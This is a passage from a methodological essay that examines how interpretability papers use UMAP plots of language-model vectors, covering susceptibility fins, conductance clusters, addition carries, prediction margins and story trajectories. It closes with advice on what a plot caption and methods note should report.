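The fin doesn't appear in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.4% of the variance. UMAP can show it because the sample is dense. Each of the 260,000 tokens has many neighbours at almost the same position along the snake, so small differences in other directions determine which are nearest. With only 16 dimensions, there is also little noise to obscure those differences. A variable with such a small share of the variance would be much harder to see among a few thousand latent vectors with 2,304 dimensions.

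The average susceptibilities of spaces also change steadily with the number of spaces before them, so the gradient exists in the original vectors. It is less certain that the gradient reflects counting. A long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict, and susceptibility depends on the loss, so the gradient could follow predictability instead. Comparing spaces that have the same loss but different numbers of spaces before them could test this. Showing that the model uses a count would require an intervention like the one in the character-count study.

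At step 9,000 the fin was a separate island, and it stayed separate when the researchers raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125. This is a weak test, because in a group of several hundred tokens, each token's nearest neighbours can all come from within the group at either setting. Training the model again was more informative. All four trained models developed a fin, but only two showed it breaking away from the body first. The researchers note that the fin is probably prominent partly because their tokenizer produces many separate spaces.

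### 510 clusters that don't come from the plot

Gordon and colleagues extended this work to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, using 780,000 tokens and 32 numbers per token. They again used UMAP in three dimensions with 45 neighbours, but call its role "purely illustrative" and base no claim on the plot alone. They found their clusters in the neighbour graph, using a measure called conductance. For a group of points that makes up no more than half the graph,

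conductance = weight of links leaving the group / total link weight of its points

If the points in a group have a total link weight of 1,000 and links worth 100 lead outside, the conductance is 0.1. A small random set of points has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside. The search works as follows:

1. Link each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links to closer ones.
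2. Start a random walk from a random token, jumping back to the start with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Add tokens to a group in that order, and keep the group at the point where its conductance is lowest.
4. Reject the group if it has fewer than 20 tokens or contains nearly every token the walk reached. Then start again from a token that no earlier round has removed.

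This produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same character, such as an opening bracket in a function call and one in a list of options. Others group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should". The researchers read 30 random clusters and found that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

They then measured the conductance of the same groups of tokens in graphs built from five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Conductance was well below 1 in all five, while random sets scored about 1. They conclude that the clusters are genuine patterns that larger models also respond to.

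The check shows that these tokens stay near one another across models. But having lower conductance than random sets does not show that the groups are separate, because any compact piece of a continuum also has low conductance. Suppose points lie evenly along a line and each is linked to the 22 nearest on either side. A stretch of 1,000 points has 44,000 link ends, and only 506 links leave the stretch, so its conductance is about 0.01 even though the line has no gaps. A fairer comparison would be to run the same search on null data and see how low the conductance gets.

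Searches of the larger models from scratch found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that responding to more patterns may blur the clusters.

They also compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from the larger Pythia-70M. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens, and nearly all of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. This evidence is useful because it comes from latent vectors instead of susceptibilities. It supports the themes of about half the clusters, but it doesn't support their boundaries.

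The plot by itself would support only the claim that some kinds of token have similar susceptibility vectors. It also uses slightly different data from the clusters, because the researchers subtracted each vector's own average before clustering but not before plotting. An island that doesn't match a cluster is therefore no reason to doubt either one.

### One continuous shape or several curves

*The Shape of Addition* includes two plots of how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The main plot shows final-layer latent vectors for the fifth digit of the answer, and was made with cosine distance, n_neighbors = 300 and min_dist = 0.3. The points form ten large clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and each cluster splits by the carry from the column to the right.

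Threads of dots connect neighbouring groups. Each thread contains additions whose current column has the same last digit before the carry. If that digit is 1, then carries of 0, 1 and 2 lead to answers of 1, 2 and 3, and the thread runs through those three groups. The paper concludes that position along a thread encodes a continuous "carry potential", Φ. For example, if the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11 and the rest are zero, then

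Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the true carry is 1, the whole-number part. On this account the model makes mistakes when noise pushes its estimate of Φ past a whole number.

The second picture is the Aligned UMAP sequence described earlier, where ten groups of ten give way to an ellipse and then to separate curves. The paper's explanation that the alignment tore the curves apart is plausible, since ordinary UMAP and t-SNE both show connected threads. But the main picture also contains dense groups with few dots between them. A modest change in the balance between pull and push could make such data look connected or broken, as with the line of 20 clouds earlier.

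The best evidence for continuity therefore comes from outside the plots. In the original 2,560 dimensions, distance from the centre of a group changes steadily with Φ along most of the threads, except near the two threads that would have to run from 9 back to 0. Mistakes also become much more common as Φ approaches a whole number, and a simple model of noisy rounding fits the error rates with an R² of 0.80.

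The researchers also moved latent vectors along the line between two neighbouring groups. In the examples they show, vectors that produced correct answers needed a shift of about 0.5 to change the digit, while vectors that produced wrong answers and lay close to a boundary needed only 0.1 to 0.3. This supports the claim that the direction affects the answer, although the detailed example covers only one thread.

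The paper also reports a trustworthiness of 0.995 for the UMAP plot and 0.863 for PCA. The UMAP score is good evidence that the plot keeps regions together, but not that it preserves fine threads, because large samples make high scores easy to reach.

The main plot includes, as landmarks, the ten vectors that the model uses to score the digits 0 to 9. The researchers state that adding these doesn't alter the geometry. Ten points among thousands probably make little difference, but in the experiment by Bergam and colleagues, adding a single point made two t-SNE islands disappear. Running UMAP again without the landmarks would show whether they changed the plot.

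One could conclude from the main plot alone that the vectors encode the digit the model is about to write and something about the carry. A histogram of vectors along the line between neighbouring groups would show how empty the space between them is.

### Prediction margin and the edges of islands

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* colours final-layer latent vectors by prediction margin. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the margin is the difference between the two highest logits. A margin of 0 means the two tokens are tied, and a margin of 0.5 means the top-scoring token is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely as the second.

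The paper used about 1,800 vectors per layer from Wikipedia text. In its UMAP plots of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, high-margin dots lie inside the islands and low-margin dots lie between them. The paper calls this "direct visual confirmation" of its theory that each token has its own region of the latent space and that the model is least certain near the boundaries.

Part of this is true by definition. When two tokens tie for the highest score, the vector lies on the boundary between their regions, whatever the plot looks like. The plot would need to show that its islands match those regions, and colouring by margin can't establish that. According to the paper itself, an island corresponds to one or more regions.

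Low margins are also common in the three models, where 40% to 45% of positions have a margin below 0.5. That would be about 700 to 800 of 1,800 dots, which is a lot for the "thin shell" near the boundaries that the paper describes.

The same plots coloured by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its predictions, look like the reverse of the margin plots, even though the rank correlation between margin and entropy is only −0.16 to −0.23 across the six models in the study. Two variables this weakly related can still both show smooth trends when a reader looks at regional averages. The correlation also does not measure where the vectors lie.

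The plot is a good reason to test directly whether uncertain vectors lie at the edges, but it can't replace that test. The test would take each vector's 15 nearest neighbours in the latent space and count how many have a different top-ranked token. If uncertain vectors do lie at the edges, that count should rise as the margin falls.

The paper also interprets a sequence of plots from different layers as a change from diffuse points to sharp clusters. UMAP evens out density separately in each plot, so sharper islands in the last layer don't necessarily mean wider gaps. The paper's spectral plots arrange the points along a parabola, which it presents as evidence of a mainly one-dimensional structure. But as discussed earlier, spectral methods can produce such arcs that have no scientific meaning. The paper's own estimates of the latent vectors' dimension are also well above one, peaking at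 about 19 to 22 in the middle layers.

### Smooth paths through stories

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) plotted how a representation changes as Gemma-2-2B reads a story. Each dot is a code, the list of feature values that an autoencoder computes from a latent vector, rather than the vector itself. They compared standard sparse autoencoders with a new kind that splits each vector into a part that is predictable from the model's earlier vectors in the text and a part that is new.

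In a three-dimensional UMAP plot, the codes from standard autoencoders jumped around and clustered by word, with different occurrences of "and" close together. The predictable part followed a smooth curve through the story. The researchers connect this with findings that human brain activity follows straighter paths as people take in a story or a film.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself, which computes the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their earlier tokens. If the weights were equal, after 100 tokens the next one would move the average only about 1% of the way towards its own code, so even a random sequence of words would produce a slow, smooth path. The real weights are unequal, which makes the effect weaker. Making the same plot for a story with its sentences shuffled would show how much of the curve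 depends on the narrative.

UMAP also can't show how straight a path is, because it doesn't preserve angles or long distances. A reader could conclude from the plot alone that consecutive tokens have similar predictable codes.

Lubana and colleagues give better evidence from the codes themselves. They divided the changes in Gemma's latent vectors over time into a slow half and a fast half, then measured how closely the patterns of similarity in the codes matched those in each half, with 1 meaning identical. The predictable part of the codes scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Codes from standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and about 0.54 with the fast half.

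Another test used 50 generated stories with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while standard codes showed little similarity in either case. This supports the claim that the predictable codes follow events, but tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text, which could explain some of the similarity. Comparing only pairs the same number of tokens apart would control for distance.

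### Six emotions on a page

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* also studies stories, using latent vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. One figure compares human ratings of six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) with a UMAP plot of the model's average vector for each. The human ratings have two axes, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). The post concludes that the model's representations mirror the arrangement of the human ratings.

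The post gives no UMAP settings, and its caption could describe either of two procedures. If the researchers ran UMAP on the six averages, each point would have only five others to link to, so the default settings would link every emotion to every other and the layout would show little about which are closest. If they ran UMAP on individual vectors and then averaged the dots' positions, an average could land in empty space, and its position would depend on gaps that UMAP doesn't measure.

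Six points are also easy to match by eye, especially since one can rotate or reflect a UMAP plot freely. One can make this comparison without UMAP by correlating the 15 distances between the six averages in the latent space with the 15 distances between the human ratings. There are 720 ways to assign the six names to the six averages, so if the correct assignment gave the highest correlation, the p-value would be 1/720, or about 0.001.

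Goodfire cites earlier studies that found a similar arrangement, including *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, so the conclusion may well be right, but the plot adds little to that evidence. The post presents the work as a simple case study and focuses mainly on how the vectors move from sentence to sentence.

### A map of descriptions

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped written descriptions of autoencoder features, so the map shows the geometry of the text encoder that turned those descriptions into vectors.

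If someone shuffled the descriptions among the features, nearly every dot would belong to the wrong feature, but the map would look exactly the same. The map's islands therefore can't be evidence about how the original language model arranges its features.

A wrong or vague description also puts a feature in the wrong place on the plot. Two features with similar descriptions may have almost perpendicular directions in the latent space, or rarely activate on the same text. Features that each encode part of one variable may have very different descriptions.

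The map is still useful as an index. A researcher looking for features related to medicine can find candidates in one region, then examine when they are active. One could also compare each feature's nearest neighbours on the map with the features most often active alongside it, to learn whether the original model also groups these features.

### What to report with a plot

A caption should give the reader enough to interpret the picture:

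- what one dot represents, including the model, layer and token, and whether the dots are latent vectors or something computed from them;
- how many dots there are, and how many independent texts they come from;
- what the colours mean and who or what assigned the labels;
- whether the picture is one view of a three-dimensional plot, and whether the researchers aligned the layout, used labels to make it or added landmarks;
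- which pattern they tested in the original space, and the result.

The methods note should let someone else repeat the work:

- how the researchers chose the inputs, including any balancing;
- the preprocessing, distance measure, n_neighbors, min_dist, starting layout, random seed and software version;
- which other settings, samples and trained models they tried, and which patterns did not reappear;
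- how well the plot preserves neighbours, both overall and within the pattern of interest;
- what the same procedure produces from null data or shuffled inputs.

A caption of a few lines can hold most of this information. For the serpent plot by Wang and colleagues, it could read: "This plot shows susceptibility vectors (16 attention heads) for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, at the end of training. It is one view of a three-dimensional UMAP made with n_neighbors = 45, min_dist = 0.1 and standardised columns. Colours show token type. The first principal component explains 95% of the variance. The fin appeared in all four trained models, but separated from the body during training in only two."
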